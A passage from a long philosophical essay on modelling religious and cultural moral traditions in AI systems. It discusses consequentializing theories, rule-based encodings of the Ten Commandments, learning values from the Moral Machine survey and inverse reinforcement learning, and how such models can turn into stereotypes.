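Brown argues that some theories resist even this treatment. He assumes that a consequentialist must have exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds and must always count all and only the top-ranked options as right. He then proves that this requirement is equivalent to three conditions, each of which rules out some familiar moral theories.

One condition is that the verdict can't depend on who is choosing. Suppose that in one world you violate a right and I don't, while in another I violate one and you don't. Under a theory of constraints, I should choose the first world and you should choose the second, and no single ranking can support both choices. Brown considers indexing the ranking to agents, but finds that many different indexed rankings then fit the verdicts equally well, so none of them deserves to be called "the good". Howard disagrees in *Consequentialism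 and the Agent's Point of View*, claiming that constraints are consistent with a value that is the same for everyone. For someone building a moral model, this is mostly a dispute about what to call consequentialism, because a program can use a separate ranking for each agent whatever the theory is called.

Brown's condition about moral dilemmas matters more in practice. Suppose a tradition absolutely forbids two kinds of act, and someone must do one or the other. Every option is then wrong. But a model that picks the option with the highest total always recommends something, because some total is always highest or tied for highest. The model could add a warning that even the best option breaks a rule, but it would have to check the rules separately from the ranking.

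According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreier answers the argument about dilemmas by claiming that no plausible theory contains them. A philosopher looking for the best moral theory can reasonably give that answer, but someone who wants to represent a tradition faithfully can't. If the tradition's teachers believe that a person can face a choice between two wrongs, a builder who removes such cases has revised the tradition's teaching.

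The last condition, which Brown calls dominance, concerns theories that require only a good enough result. His example is a rule that counts an act as right if it produces at least 80% of the well-being that the best alternative would. When the options produce 100, 80 and 120 units, the threshold is 96, so 100 is acceptable and 80 isn't. If 60 replaces 120, the threshold drops to 80, so 80 becomes acceptable too. No ranking can produce both results if only top-ranked options count as right, because 80 and 100 would have to tie in the second case, and 80 would then be right in the first case as well. This limit is easier for a builder to accommodate, because a program can calculate the same scores and return every option at or above the threshold instead of only the highest.

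### The same verdicts for different reasons

The rewriting may change a tradition's reasons even if it preserves every verdict. In the rewritten Ten Commandments, lying is wrong because it leads to a lower-ranked outcome, whereas in the original it is wrong because God wills that people not lie. Lahoz-Beltra's models are secularised, so they couldn't contain the original reason even if all their verdicts were correct.

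Building a consequentialist copy of a theory doesn't make the theory itself consequentialist. Brown compares this to hiring a painter to paint your red house blue, who instead builds a blue replica next door and leaves your house red. Brown suggests that a consequentialist could get round this by defining "the good" as whatever one ought to maximise. The original theory was then about "the good" all along, but only because the word has lost its ordinary meaning. A believer told that the model maximises the good would probably take it to mean something else.

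The rewriting also works in other directions. The Stanford entry shows how to turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory by assuming that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises happiness. Utilitarianism can also become a religious theory if we hold that God, being perfectly good, wills us to maximise happiness. The religious and secular versions agree about every act. Even a perfect match with a tradition's verdicts therefore can't identify a model's tradition, because the model would match any other theory with the same verdicts just as well.

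Some philosophers think a model that reproduces all of a tradition's verdicts has lost nothing. Dreier argues that if two theories must agree in every possible case, they are the same theory in different notation, like a temperature given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. If he is right, the tradition has no separate reasons for the model to keep. But a believer doesn't treat God's will as notation. It may be why she obeys when obedience is hard, and why she thinks of a lie as an offence against someone. A tradition also includes its members' continuing argument about why its rules hold.

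Even those who side with Dreier face a practical difficulty. Douglas Portmore's general procedure for the rewriting ranks the outcome of every act that the original theory permits above the outcomes of the alternatives it forbids. Anyone following it must already know what the theory permits, so the ranking cannot help them find out how a tradition's rules apply to a new case, which is usually the reason for building a moral model.

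The exception is when the facts are uncertain. Seth Lazar takes the verdicts his own non-consequentialist theory gives when all the facts are known, rewrites them as a ranking, and uses decision theory to extend them to uncertain cases. He describes his interest in the rewriting as "purely instrumental". That seems the right attitude for an engineer too, provided nobody mistakes the ranking for the tradition's own explanation. *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* similarly argues that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of non-consequentialist theories but isn't necessarily ethically neutral, and that a model with the right answers may still fail to capture what motivates those theories.

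### The Ten Commandments as a data file

A builder can avoid the rewriting by storing the rules explicitly instead of as weights. Rautenbach and Keet (2020) do this in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* for several moral theories, including a Christian one in which acts are right if God wills them. Each rule in their format has a label such as "kill" or "lie", a setting for whether such acts are good or bad, and a setting for whom the rule protects.

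The Christian file has six rules, which condemn blasphemy, killing, adultery, theft and lying, and require respect for parents. Rautenbach and Keet reduce the Ten Commandments to these six by merging the first four into the rule against blasphemy and dropping the last, because coveting is a desire and not an action. The merger removes the day of rest, one of the few commandments that obviously applies to a machine that can run every day. Even "the first four" is a denominational choice, since Catholics and Lutherans count honouring one's parents as the fourth. Rautenbach and Keet expect such variation and let denominations add rules, but not remove them.

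They try the file on a version of the trolley problem. A runaway train is heading for five people, and the system that controls the track can divert it towards a single worker. Under the Christian rules, the system must not divert the train, because that would kill the worker. The rule holds whether five people or five thousand are on the main line. A rule like this is much closer to "even if outcomes could be 'better'" than any finite weight would be.

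The rule-based model may be too strict, however. The worker's death does nothing to save the five, so someone who accepts double effect could well allow diverting the train. Rautenbach and Keet say that divine command theory is known for its focus on intentions, but they leave intentions out of the file as an overcomplication. As a result, the weighted Christian model's verdict is to kill the healthy woman for her organs, while the rule-based model's is not to divert the train. A Christian who relies on double effect could reject both verdicts because neither model takes into account whether the death is a means or a side effect.

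A short list of rules also leaves out a lot. In another of their cases, an injured alcoholic named Mia is already very drunk and tells her care robot to bring her more alcohol. The commandments don't cover drunkenness, so the robot is permitted to obey or refuse, and the manufacturer's settings determine which it does. Christian teachers have said a lot about drunkenness, so a buyer of a "Christian" care robot might be surprised to learn that the manufacturer chose its policy on the subject.

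When the rules do apply, someone still has to interpret them. In a third case, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where the drug is illegal. Rautenbach and Keet find that only the rule against lying is relevant and conclude that the house should inform the police. But staying silent isn't lying, and none of the six rules requires anyone to volunteer information. The conclusion comes from Rautenbach and Keet, who had to work through the cases themselves because the file only stores rules.

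A tradition's rules can also conflict. In one example, an axe murderer asks a Christian where the Christian's mother is. Rautenbach and Keet say that the Christian must either lie or have his mother killed, and so must compromise on one commandment or the other. Their format doesn't resolve the conflict, but it supports a program that reports it and declines to decide. This at least leaves open the possibility that the case may be a dilemma, which choosing the option with the highest total would hide.

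Their treatment of the trolley problem complicates the example. There they count only direct killing, so letting five people die doesn't break the rule. By that standard, telling the murderer the truth isn't killing either, and the rule against killing raises no conflict. The son would have to answer truthfully unless betraying his mother counts as failing to respect a parent. Kant notoriously accepted that one must tell the truth even to a murderer, and *Thinging Ethics for Software Engineers* (Al-Fedaghi, 2018) models his reasoning as a diagram for programmers. A Christian needn't agree with Kant, but she can only record her disagreement in the file by adding another rule.

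Rautenbach and Keet suggest that a later version could weight the principles or rank them by importance. With weights, enough lies would eventually outweigh a killing, whereas a ranking would put the rule against killing ahead of the rule against lying, however many lies that required. A builder who ranked the rules could still use a weighted sum to choose among the options that break none of them. This combination is the more promising design for a tradition with constraints, but the program would still need a person, or a much better account of intention than either model has, to determine which acts count as killing.

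## Checking a model that learned its values from a group's behaviour

A builder who has no good source for weights or rules can try to infer them from what people do. When someone gives up one thing to get another, her choice is evidence of how much she values each. With enough choices, a program can estimate the weights that best explain them. Researchers have tried this with survey answers and recordings of a game. But a program can describe a group's behaviour accurately and still misrepresent what the group's tradition teaches.

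### The Moral Machine survey

Visitors to the Moral Machine website, which opened in June 2016, saw a driverless car that was about to kill one of two groups and clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five characters from a cast of 20, including babies, doctors, criminals and dogs. A session had 13 dilemmas, including two each on gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number of characters. The website also varied at random who would die if the car stayed on course, who was inside it, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

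Because many features varied at once, the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered on average. For example, the probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones. *The Moral Machine experiment* reports that the strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

The respondents chose to visit the site, so they don't represent their countries. About 490,000 visitors also answered questions about themselves, and how religious they were made almost no difference to their choices. The analysis didn't compare one religion with another, but the result is still discouraging for anyone hoping to extract a religion's ethics from such data.

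The researchers gave each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents nine scores, one per preference. To form the clusters, they started with every country on its own and repeatedly merged the groups with the most similar scores. The clusters don't match religious traditions very well. The Eastern cluster groups Japan and Taiwan with Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, countries that Lahoz-Beltra would divide between his East Asian and Islamic models. Many Catholic countries in Europe are in the Western cluster, while those in Latin America are in the Southern one, along with France.

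Only two preferences were about equally strong in all three clusters, a moderate one for sparing people who obey the law and a weak one for sparing pedestrians over passengers. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster, which also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

Some of the differences between countries probably have little to do with moral teaching. Respondents in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly, and the researchers suggest that living with inequality may affect people's moral preferences. A model trained on answers from such a country might rank an executive above a homeless man partly because incomes there are unequal, though few religious teachers, if any, would approve of that ranking.

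In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim and colleagues break each character down into features, such as "male" and "old", before inferring the weight of each feature. They tested their program on samples drawn from 10,000 respondents, using each person's first eight answers to predict the last five. The predictions improved as the samples grew, because what the program learned about the group helped it predict each member's answers.

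Kim and colleagues call the group's average weights its "group norm". But a norm can be what people usually do or what they are supposed to do, and an average describes only the first. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* objects that Kim and colleagues explain how people reach a decision, whereas someone designing a moral machine would want to know whether the machine is moral. A later analysis of the survey, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), added moral principles to the weighted sum, which may describe people's answers better but still only describes them.

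### What forced choices leave out

The survey didn't include the option of saying that a car should ignore gender or age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, put similar questions to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Some had to choose whom the car should kill, and 87.7% of them saved women over men. Others could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% of them did. Bigman and Gray compare the forced choice to making people choose between Black and white victims, which might reveal a racial bias but wouldn't show that people want cars to discriminate by race.

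In a reply published alongside the article, Awad and colleagues pointed out that "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third, and that the third could equally have been worded as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. In a second study with more neutral wording, support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half the questions, though 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender.

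Awad and colleagues also had their own unpublished data. After a session, users could see an estimate of their preferences on a set of sliders and correct it, and 585,531 of them moved at least one. The most common final position on age still wasn't equality, so the preference for the young doesn't seem to be just a product of forced choices. On social status, users' choices had favoured high-status characters, but their sliders favoured equality. Awad and colleagues suspect an implicit bias that users would be unhappy to see a car act on. A model trained only on the choices would learn this bias without learning that users reject it.

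### Inferring a reward from a series of actions

Inverse reinforcement learning extends this approach from single choices to sequences of actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A typical program starts with recordings of what people did and a guess at the reward function. It works out which behaviour would earn the most reward under that guess, compares this with the recordings, and adjusts the guess. It repeats these steps until the predicted behaviour is close enough to the recorded behaviour. The program can then act on the learned reward, even in situations the recordings don't cover.

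In the onion-soup study by Oliveira and colleagues, the guess is a small neural network that calculates a reward from 18 numbers describing the game. The adjustment for each situation *s* is

$$\mu_D(s) - \mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$$

The first term is how often the human players were in that situation, and the second is the program's estimate of how often it would be in it. If people leave onions on the bridge more often than the program would, the difference is positive and the reward for an onion on the bridge goes up.

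Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the simplest example, a reward that is the same whatever people do, so that every action is equally good, including the ones they took. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), algorithms use different principles to pick one reward from those that fit. The engineer chooses the principle, so the values a program finds depend partly on the engineer.

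In the soup game, the neighbouring chef had further to walk and also called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. Someone who shared because the neighbour was worse off would have behaved just like someone who shared because it kept asking. Many moralists would care about the difference, but the program's 18 numbers don't include the calls for help. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) argues that a learner without people's concepts may often be unable to recover their values. A program with no concept of a request would have to find another explanation for sharing that was prompted by one.

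### What the soup agents learned

Each round lasted a minute, and a player earned 10 points per soup. In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, compared with 0.14 for White players. That gap is less than half the standard deviation within either group, and it was statistically significant only in the first round. In the second round, the players moved to the harder kitchen, where a computer-controlled chef helped half of them. Those who got help shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, so one minute of help was enough to change the behaviour that the study treats as cultural.

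The groups also differed in gender, which the researchers mention as another possible influence on sharing. Women made up 77.9% of the White group but 51.8% of the Latino group. A program trained on everything a group does can't separate the effects of the group's culture from other influences.

The training data were 2,958 short recordings from the first round, each starting when a player picked up an onion. In 476 of them, the player gave the onion away. On a scale where an onion in one's own pot is worth 1, the value of the neighbour having an onion was 0.27 in the program trained on Latino players and 0.08 in the one trained on White players.

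The researchers then applied these rewards to six new kitchens, some of which made sharing easier and some harder. The Latino agent's reward rated sharing more highly, relative to cooking, in all six. This shows that the learned reward can be used beyond the original kitchen, but in the new kitchens the researchers compared the agents only with each other, not with people.

A second test replaced onions with money. An agent started with 5 units and a poorer neighbour with 2, both had regular expenses, and at each of 100 steps the agent could give away 1 unit or keep it. The Latino agent gave more often than the comparison agent. This was to be expected, because the researchers had decided by hand that "other agent has onion" should become "other agent has the resource", and the two agents differed only in their value for that feature, which was 0.27 for the Latino agent and 0.08 for the other.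 The test therefore doesn't show whether the 0.27 applies to money. Finding that out would require studying people.

Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't run the donation game with Latino and White participants, and that if people's choices differed from the AI's, the AI would be culturally misaligned. They cite a study in which Maasai men played an economic game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If a new description can change how people share, the way they share onions in a game may be a poor guide to how they share money. Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, is more optimistic. In a 2025 University of Washington press release, he suggests that a company could fine-tune a model on a culture's values before deploying it in that culture.

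### The comparison with a child

The researchers defend this method mainly by arguing that children learn a culture's values by watching and interacting with people, so an AI system could do the same. Earlier research inspired the study by finding that 19-month-olds from Latino and Asian households were more prone to altruism than other children. Toddlers that young can't have followed much moral argument, so the comparison is plausible, though limited.

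But parents choose what to show their children. In *AI can pick up cultural values by mimicking how kids learn*, an article from the university's Institute for Learning & Brain Sciences (I-LABS), Andrew Meltzoff, another of the researchers, says that parents "model or act in the general way they want their children to act". A mother who shares her food in front of a toddler is setting an example. The people in the soup game were playing online for a flat fee, not setting an example, and the program learned from whatever they did.

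Children also get corrected. A boy who grabs his cousin's toy has to give it back, and he learns that some things people do are wrong. The program is corrected only for behaving differently from the group. If the boy's mother explains that he should share because his cousin has nothing to play with, he can work out that the reason doesn't apply when his cousin has plenty of toys. The program has a number instead of a reason, and the researchers had to decide what that number meant outside the kitchen.

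A boy raised in a tradition may later tell his parents that the way they treat the family next door goes against what they taught him about strangers. Traditions change partly through objections like this. An agent whose only standard is matching the group's behaviour would treat the objection as a mistake.

Builders can supply some of what is missing from a record of a group's behaviour by also training the program on people's judgements of behaviour. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person compares two sequences of actions and picks the better one, which is a kind of correction. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) trains a program to tell acceptable conduct from unacceptable using *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic in which one boy behaves badly and the other behaves well.

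Oliveira and colleagues also recognise that children pick up racial bias from adults and that an AI might do the same. They suggest filters to block discrimination and violations of a society's laws or principles. But the standard these filters apply can't come from the behaviour they are supposed to filter.

### When a tradition condemns what its members do

Lahoz-Beltra cites Romans 3 against doing evil for a good end. In the same chapter, Paul writes that all have sinned. If Paul is right, the average conduct of Christians can't be the standard of Christian ethics.

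Suppose most merchants in a Muslim town give 1% of their savings to charity each year, although the religious duty of *zakat* generally requires 2.5% of savings above a threshold. A program that learned from the merchants would give 1% too. Adding data from a thousand more such merchants would only reinforce that result. A jurist would say the merchants owe more, and many of them would probably agree.

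The program misses this because inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people act to best serve their values. If they give too little, it infers that they don't care much about giving. To infer that they care but fall short, it would need an account of how people fail to live up to their values. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that researchers can relax some assumptions about human rationality, but that the problem is impossible to solve without any. The same 1% could come from a merchant who values charity highly but gives in to temptation, or from one who values it less and gives exactly what he intends. The tradition's teaching could help a builder decide between them, but then the model would no longer be learning its ethics from behaviour alone.

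Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that moral reasoning between people and machines requires a system that can represent norms explicitly. They also point out that ethical appraisal involves counterfactuals. One example is what the merchants should have paid, which no recording contains.

More recent work makes the learned values easier to inspect. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate what a value means in a given setting from how much weight an agent gives it. A critic could use this method to ask whether two groups understand generosity differently or just give it different weight. So far, though, they have tested it only in simulations of firefighting and of choosing a route through a city. The method also represents values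 as a weighted sum, so it would have the usual trouble with constraints.

A defender of learning from behaviour can reply that practice is part of a tradition. People learn how to welcome a guest or comfort a widow largely by watching others, and a model built only from texts might seem foreign to the believers it was meant to represent. Both Jewish and Islamic law give some customs legal force. Oliveira and colleagues define culture as including behaviour, so by their definition a model of a group's behaviour captures part of its culture.

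This is a good reason to study practice, but communities still distinguish their customs from their lapses. Islamic jurists generally don't accept a custom that contradicts scripture, so the merchants' 1% wouldn't become a rule just because everyone paid it. The payments alone won't show whether the merchants consider 1% a custom or a lapse, but other behaviour might. People tend to teach their customs to their children and to hide or apologise for their lapses. If the merchants lie to one another about how much they gave, that is evidence that they accept the higher standard. A builder learning the town's ethics from its behaviour should therefore record the lies and apologies as well as the payments.

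The builder could also choose more carefully whom the model learns from. Engineers call the people in the recordings "experts", a term that fits poorly when they are 300 strangers making soup. Islam treats the Prophet's conduct as a norm, and scholars have derived rules from reports of what he did. "Expert" is a reasonable description of him, but it is the tradition's teaching that identifies him as one, and a program that averaged the behaviour of everyone in Medina would not have picked him out.

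## Telling a tradition from a stereotype of it

Averaging a group's behaviour gives a picture of a typical member, which is easily mistaken for a picture of the whole group. Lahoz-Beltra gives duty more weight in his Eastern cars than in his Western ones because, he says, Eastern cultures are "more deontologically oriented". Many readers would recognise this description, and some would call it a stereotype. A model built on a stereotype can be hard to spot because its verdicts differ from other models' in the way outsiders expect.

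### What makes a generalisation a stereotype

Blum (2004), in *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, defines stereotypes as false or misleading generalisations about groups that people hold in a way that resists counterevidence. In one of his examples, Jim believes that Finnish-Americans are dishonest. When he meets one who seems honest, he either doubts what he sees or treats the person as an exception. In another example, someone grows up hearing that people in the American Midwest are unfriendly, goes there, finds them much like people elsewhere and drops the belief. Both beliefs are false, but Blum counts only Jim's as a stereotype because Jim holds on to it despite the evidence.

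A Python script can't be stubborn in this way, because it doesn't believe anything. Blum distinguishes stereotypes, which are images that circulate in a culture, from stereotyping, which happens in a person's mind. A script can store the image, and the people who build it or read its results can do the stereotyping. So it makes sense to ask the builders what evidence would lead them to change the weights. A survey in which Western and Eastern drivers cared equally about duty ought to count against giving them average weights of 0.8 and 1.3.

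True statistics can make a stereotype look better supported than it is. Suppose 40% of people in one country put duty ahead of saving lives, compared with 30% in another. People in the first country are more likely to put duty first, but most of them don't. Blum thinks we shouldn't call a statistic like this the "kernel of truth" in a stereotype, since the stereotype implies that at least a large majority have the trait. He would rather call the stereotype false or misleading and state the comparison separately.

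Beeghly, in *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, argues that the definition of a stereotype shouldn't require it to be false. Many stereotypes are what linguists call generics, sentences like "women are empathetic" that don't specify "all" or "most." She cites the linguist Ariel Cohen, who holds that some generics are true if at least half the group has the trait, while others are true if the trait is more common in the group than outside it. By the second standard, "people in the first country put duty first" is true if 40% of them do and 30% of outsiders do.

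Beeghly's main worry is that people can defend a harmful generalisation by pointing out that it is true. In *Nguyen v. INS* (2001), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that made it harder for unmarried American fathers than for mothers to pass citizenship to children born abroad. Justice Kennedy wrote that mothers have a better chance of forming a close relationship with their children, and he denied that this was a stereotype. Beeghly reads him as denying it partly because he thought it was true. Nguyen lost the case even though he had lived with his father in Texas since he was six.

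Beeghly prefers to define stereotypes by their function. Drawing on the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, she describes them as controlling images, which regulate how people see and treat the members of a group. Some are flattering, such as "grandparents are wise". According to Trakas (2025), in *Introduction to the book symposium*, Katherine Puddifoot's book *How Stereotypes Deceive Us* makes a related point when it rejects the idea that stereotypes mislead people simply because they are always inaccurate.

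This is partly a dispute about a word, and Blum says he isn't calling the broader usage flatly wrong. Both accounts are useful for checking a moral model because they help identify different mistakes. A good survey could show that a weight is false. But suppose a care robot's designers correctly learn that most families in a town expect a daughter to nurse her elderly father. If the robot then assigns her every night shift without asking her, it treats her according to a stereotype in Beeghly's sense, and no survey of the town would reveal the problem.

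Blum also thinks all stereotypes, even flattering ones, do some harm because they hide people's individuality and the variety within a group, and make the group seem more foreign than it is. Teachers who assume Asian-American students do well may fail to notice one who is struggling. Blum imagines a man of Caribbean origin whose colleague talks as though all Black people shared one ethnicity and culture. The man can feel that she has failed to acknowledge him even if she isn't hostile. A Coptic Christian who gets a Baptist answer from a "Christian" chatbot could make a similar complaint.

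### Cultures without a core

Essentialism about culture means treating a culture as having a fixed core that all its members share. In *What's wrong with essentialism?*, Phillips (2010) finds that critics use the word "essentialism" for several different faults.

The most familiar form of stereotyping attributes a trait to everyone in a category, with a few exceptions. A model that gives every member nearly the same weights does this. Another form treats a trait produced by social conditions as part of the group's nature. If inequality explains some of the preference for high-status characters in the Moral Machine survey, the driving simulation's "Latin" label for that preference presents a partly economic effect as a cultural trait.

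Phillips also objects to speaking of a group as a single actor and to policing its membership, which means using supposedly shared traits to decide who really belongs. A member who questions one of those traits then risks losing her claim to the identity. An officially approved model carries this risk. A parish that trusted a Catholic chatbot could start to treat disagreement with it as evidence that someone wasn't properly Catholic, even on questions where the Church permits disagreement.

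Hagerty and Rubinov (2019), in *Global AI Ethics*, report a similar criticism from the anthropologist and physician Arthur Kleinman, who objects to a "trait list approach" to culture, in which the Chinese believe one thing and the Americans another. They describe a doctor in California who asked an anthropologist which cultural beliefs led a recent immigrant from Mexico to keep missing his HIV-positive son's appointments. The anthropologist found that the father drove a bus for low pay and couldn't afford to miss work. A scoring model with one set of weights per culture is a numerical trait list, and it makes the doctor's mistake easy to repeat because it can attribute differences in people's choices only to culture.

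Replacing one universal model with several cultural ones doesn't avoid essentialism. Uma Narayan's *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History* (1998) warns against essentialist contrasts between "Western" and "Third World" cultures, and argues that some forms of cultural relativism rely on the same picture of culture. Her *Undoing the 'Package Picture' of Cultures* describes how generalisations about "all women" can give way to generalisations about "Indian women" or "Muslim women" that still treat people with very different values as if they were alike. Lahoz-Beltra objects that moral machines are mostly secular and utilitarian, but his alternative similarly treats each tradition as uniform by giving it a single set of weights.

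In *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997), Amartya Sen criticises the claim by some Asian politicians that their cultures value order and discipline above political freedom. They often cited Confucius, but Sen argues that Confucius didn't recommend blind obedience to the state. When Confucius was asked how to serve a prince, he advised telling him the truth even if it offended him. If Sen is right, raising a single weight called "duty" doesn't make a model more Confucian, because a Confucian official's duty may sometimes be to disobey.

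### Why refusing to generalise doesn't help

Builders need not avoid all generalisations about traditions. Phillips doubts that anyone could analyse society without them, since induction is a form of generalisation. She quotes Narayan, who says that opposing essentialism requires checking whether generalisations are accurate and what political uses or risks they have, not "a simple-minded opposition to all generalizations". Phillips concludes that overgeneralising is partly a problem of degree.

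Phillips's discussion of forced marriage shows how the same information can be used well or badly. Several European governments raised the minimum age for bringing in a spouse from outside the European Union, arguing that this protects young people from coercion. Phillips rejects such blanket rules because they treat everyone in the affected groups as a likely victim. But she accepts that police and social workers may draw up a list of risk factors to find the young people in most danger. The list can prompt a social worker to talk to a young woman and learn that she is marrying willingly, while the age limit applies to her whatever she says.

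A moral model could use a generalisation in the same way, as a first guess that the user can correct. The robot could ask the daughter whether she wants to nurse her father. A driverless car can't ask the people in front of it about themselves, so its designers have less excuse for giving it weights based on who those people appear to be.

Leaving tradition out also causes problems. Phillips points out that if people are all fundamentally the same, it can seem that minorities lose nothing by adopting the dominant group's practices. A chatbot that ignores tradition still has to answer when a user asks whether her widowed mother should move in with her. If it usually recommends that adults live independently, it is also relying on a moral outlook, even though nobody has labelled it.

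### How much groups overlap

A generalisation is more useful as a first guess when the differences between groups are large compared with the differences within them. Statisticians compare the two by splitting the variance, a measure of how spread out people's scores are, into a part that comes from differences between the groups' averages and a part that comes from differences among people in the same group.

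In *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (2016), Taras, Steel and Kirkman combined 558 studies of cultural values and found that about 80% of the variation was within countries. Fischer and Schwartz, in *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?* (2011), analysed three sets of surveys, two of which covered more than 60 countries each. They found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for measuring culture as something a country's people share.

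A percentage of variance is hard to picture, but for two groups it can be converted into something easier. Suppose the groups are the same size, their scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and *d* is the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation within each group. Then

$$\text{share of variance between groups} = \frac{d^2}{d^2+4}$$

$$P(\text{the member of the higher group scores higher}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

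The second formula assumes that we pick one person at random from each group. Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If 10% of the variance is between the groups, *d* is about 0.67, and the person from the higher-scoring group has the higher score in about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. So even when a large survey shows a clear difference between groups, using group membership to guess who scores higher can be wrong for nearly a third of pairs.

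The table applies the formulas to two illustrative cases and to the Western and Eastern cars. These are new calculations, not figures from any of the studies.

| Comparison | Gap (*d*) | Variance between groups | Pairs in which the higher group's member scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration: 10% between groups | 0.67 | 10% | 68% |
| Illustration: 20% between groups | 1.0 | 20% | 76% |
| Cars: weight on lives | 2.0 | 50% | 92% |
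| Cars: weight on duty | 2.5 | 61% | 96% |

The figures for the cars aren't directly comparable with those from surveys, because a weight is a multiplier in a formula and a survey score summarises someone's answers. The estimate of 80% within countries also covers many countries at once, so two very different countries could be further apart than the second row suggests. But the calculation shows how uniform the simulated cultures are. Only about three of 500 Western cars would be expected to give duty more weight than the average Eastern car does.

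If the averages stayed the same, the standard deviation within each group would have to be 0.75 instead of 0.2 for the share of variance in duty weights that lies between the groups to fall to 10%. About 126 of the 500 Western cars would then give duty more weight than the average Eastern car does. The paper gives the spread only as "0.2", which could also mean a variance. In that case, about 24% of the variance in duty weights would be between the groups, and the Eastern car would give duty more weight in 79% of pairs of one Eastern and one Western car.

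In the onion-soup study, real Latino players shared more than White players in the first round, but by less than half a standard deviation on average. If sharing followed a bell curve, which it probably did only roughly, and we paired Latino and White players at random, the Latino player would have shared more in fewer than 64% of pairs.

None of this shows that moral traditions are similar, since a tradition can teach something distinctive that many of its members ignore. For a tradition, the more relevant variation is among the positions its own teachers and scholars defend. A model of Islamic law should include the opinions of more than one school, though it needn't include the opinion of every Muslim.

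### Language models asked to speak for a group

Researchers can test a language model for stereotyping by asking it to answer a questionnaire as a member of some group and comparing its answers with those of real members. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) did this with models from three developers: Llama (American), Mistral (European) and Qwen (Chinese). He used a moral questionnaire of 36 statements, which people rate from 1 to 5 by how well each describes them. Each model answered it 50 times for each of 19 cultural backgrounds, from prompts that specified little more than where the person came from.

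People's answers varied most across cultures on authority, loyalty and purity. The smallest Llama model made the cultures look too similar, especially on authority and loyalty. The smallest Mistral model showed more variation between cultures, but its answers were consistently inaccurate across them. Larger models weren't reliably better. Compared with their smaller versions, the large Mistral model came much closer to people's answers, but the large Qwen model did worse.

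The answers for Japan were the furthest off, with an average distance of 2.97 across the models and 4.335 for the worst model. Münker describes these figures as mean absolute differences, but two answers on a scale from 1 to 5 can't differ by more than 4. He may have summed differences across several parts of the questionnaire. The ranking of countries may still be sound, but the distances are hard to interpret. He also sees a pattern of better results for Western cultures, though one of the closest matches he reports was for South Africa.

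He then used analysis of variance, a statistical test, to see whether the models distinguished between cultures. The small Mistral model failed to do so on 34 of the 36 statements, and the small Qwen model on only 2. He reports that the small Llama model showed significant differences on 21 statements, but also that it failed in most cases. These reports can't both be right, because 21 is more than half of 36.

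Passing this test doesn't show that a model has avoided stereotypes. The test compares the differences between cultures with the variation among answers for the same culture. If a model gave almost the same answer all 50 times for Japan and a slightly different one all 50 times for Belgium, it would pass easily while portraying two countries in which everybody agrees. A model can misrepresent groups by making them too similar to one another or by making their members too similar, and the second fault makes the test easier to pass.

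Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson study the second fault in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025). They compared four language models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They argue that training causes flattening because it rewards a model for predicting likely text, and a minority view within a group is by definition less likely. They also argue that a model asked to speak as a member of a group may sound more like an outsider imagining that member. Online text seldom states its author's identity, so when a text does name a group, an outsider may well have written it.

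Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell question whether such questionnaires measure anything stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), they found that how a question was presented could change which culture a model seemed to match. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues didn't reliably predict its agreement on others, and prompts asking for a particular cultural perspective had erratic effects. A single score for how "Japanese" a model's values are may therefore depend heavily on the test's format.

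These results may not hold for the newest systems. Münker chose openly available models that researchers with modest computing resources could run, and he left out models from OpenAI and Anthropic. His short prompts also gave the models little detail. A person told only to answer as someone from Japan would probably give a stereotype too. A chatbot that retrieves passages from a tradition's own scholars has better material, though its builder must still choose which scholars to include.

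### Signs of a stereotype

The easiest sign of a stereotype to check for is a lack of internal disagreement. A reader can choose a question on which the tradition's scholars are known to differ and see whether the model's answers include the disagreement. The model should also be able to give the minority's reasons.

Too little spread in a model's answers is a related sign, and a builder can look for it by asking the same question many times or examining how much the weights vary. But more spread isn't always better, because random variation around an average can match the amount of disagreement in a tradition without reproducing any of the actual disagreements. Lahoz-Beltra's cars differ because a program drew their weights at random, whereas members of a tradition often differ for reasons. Two jurists may disagree about one ruling because they interpret a text differently, and that will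 affect their other rulings too.

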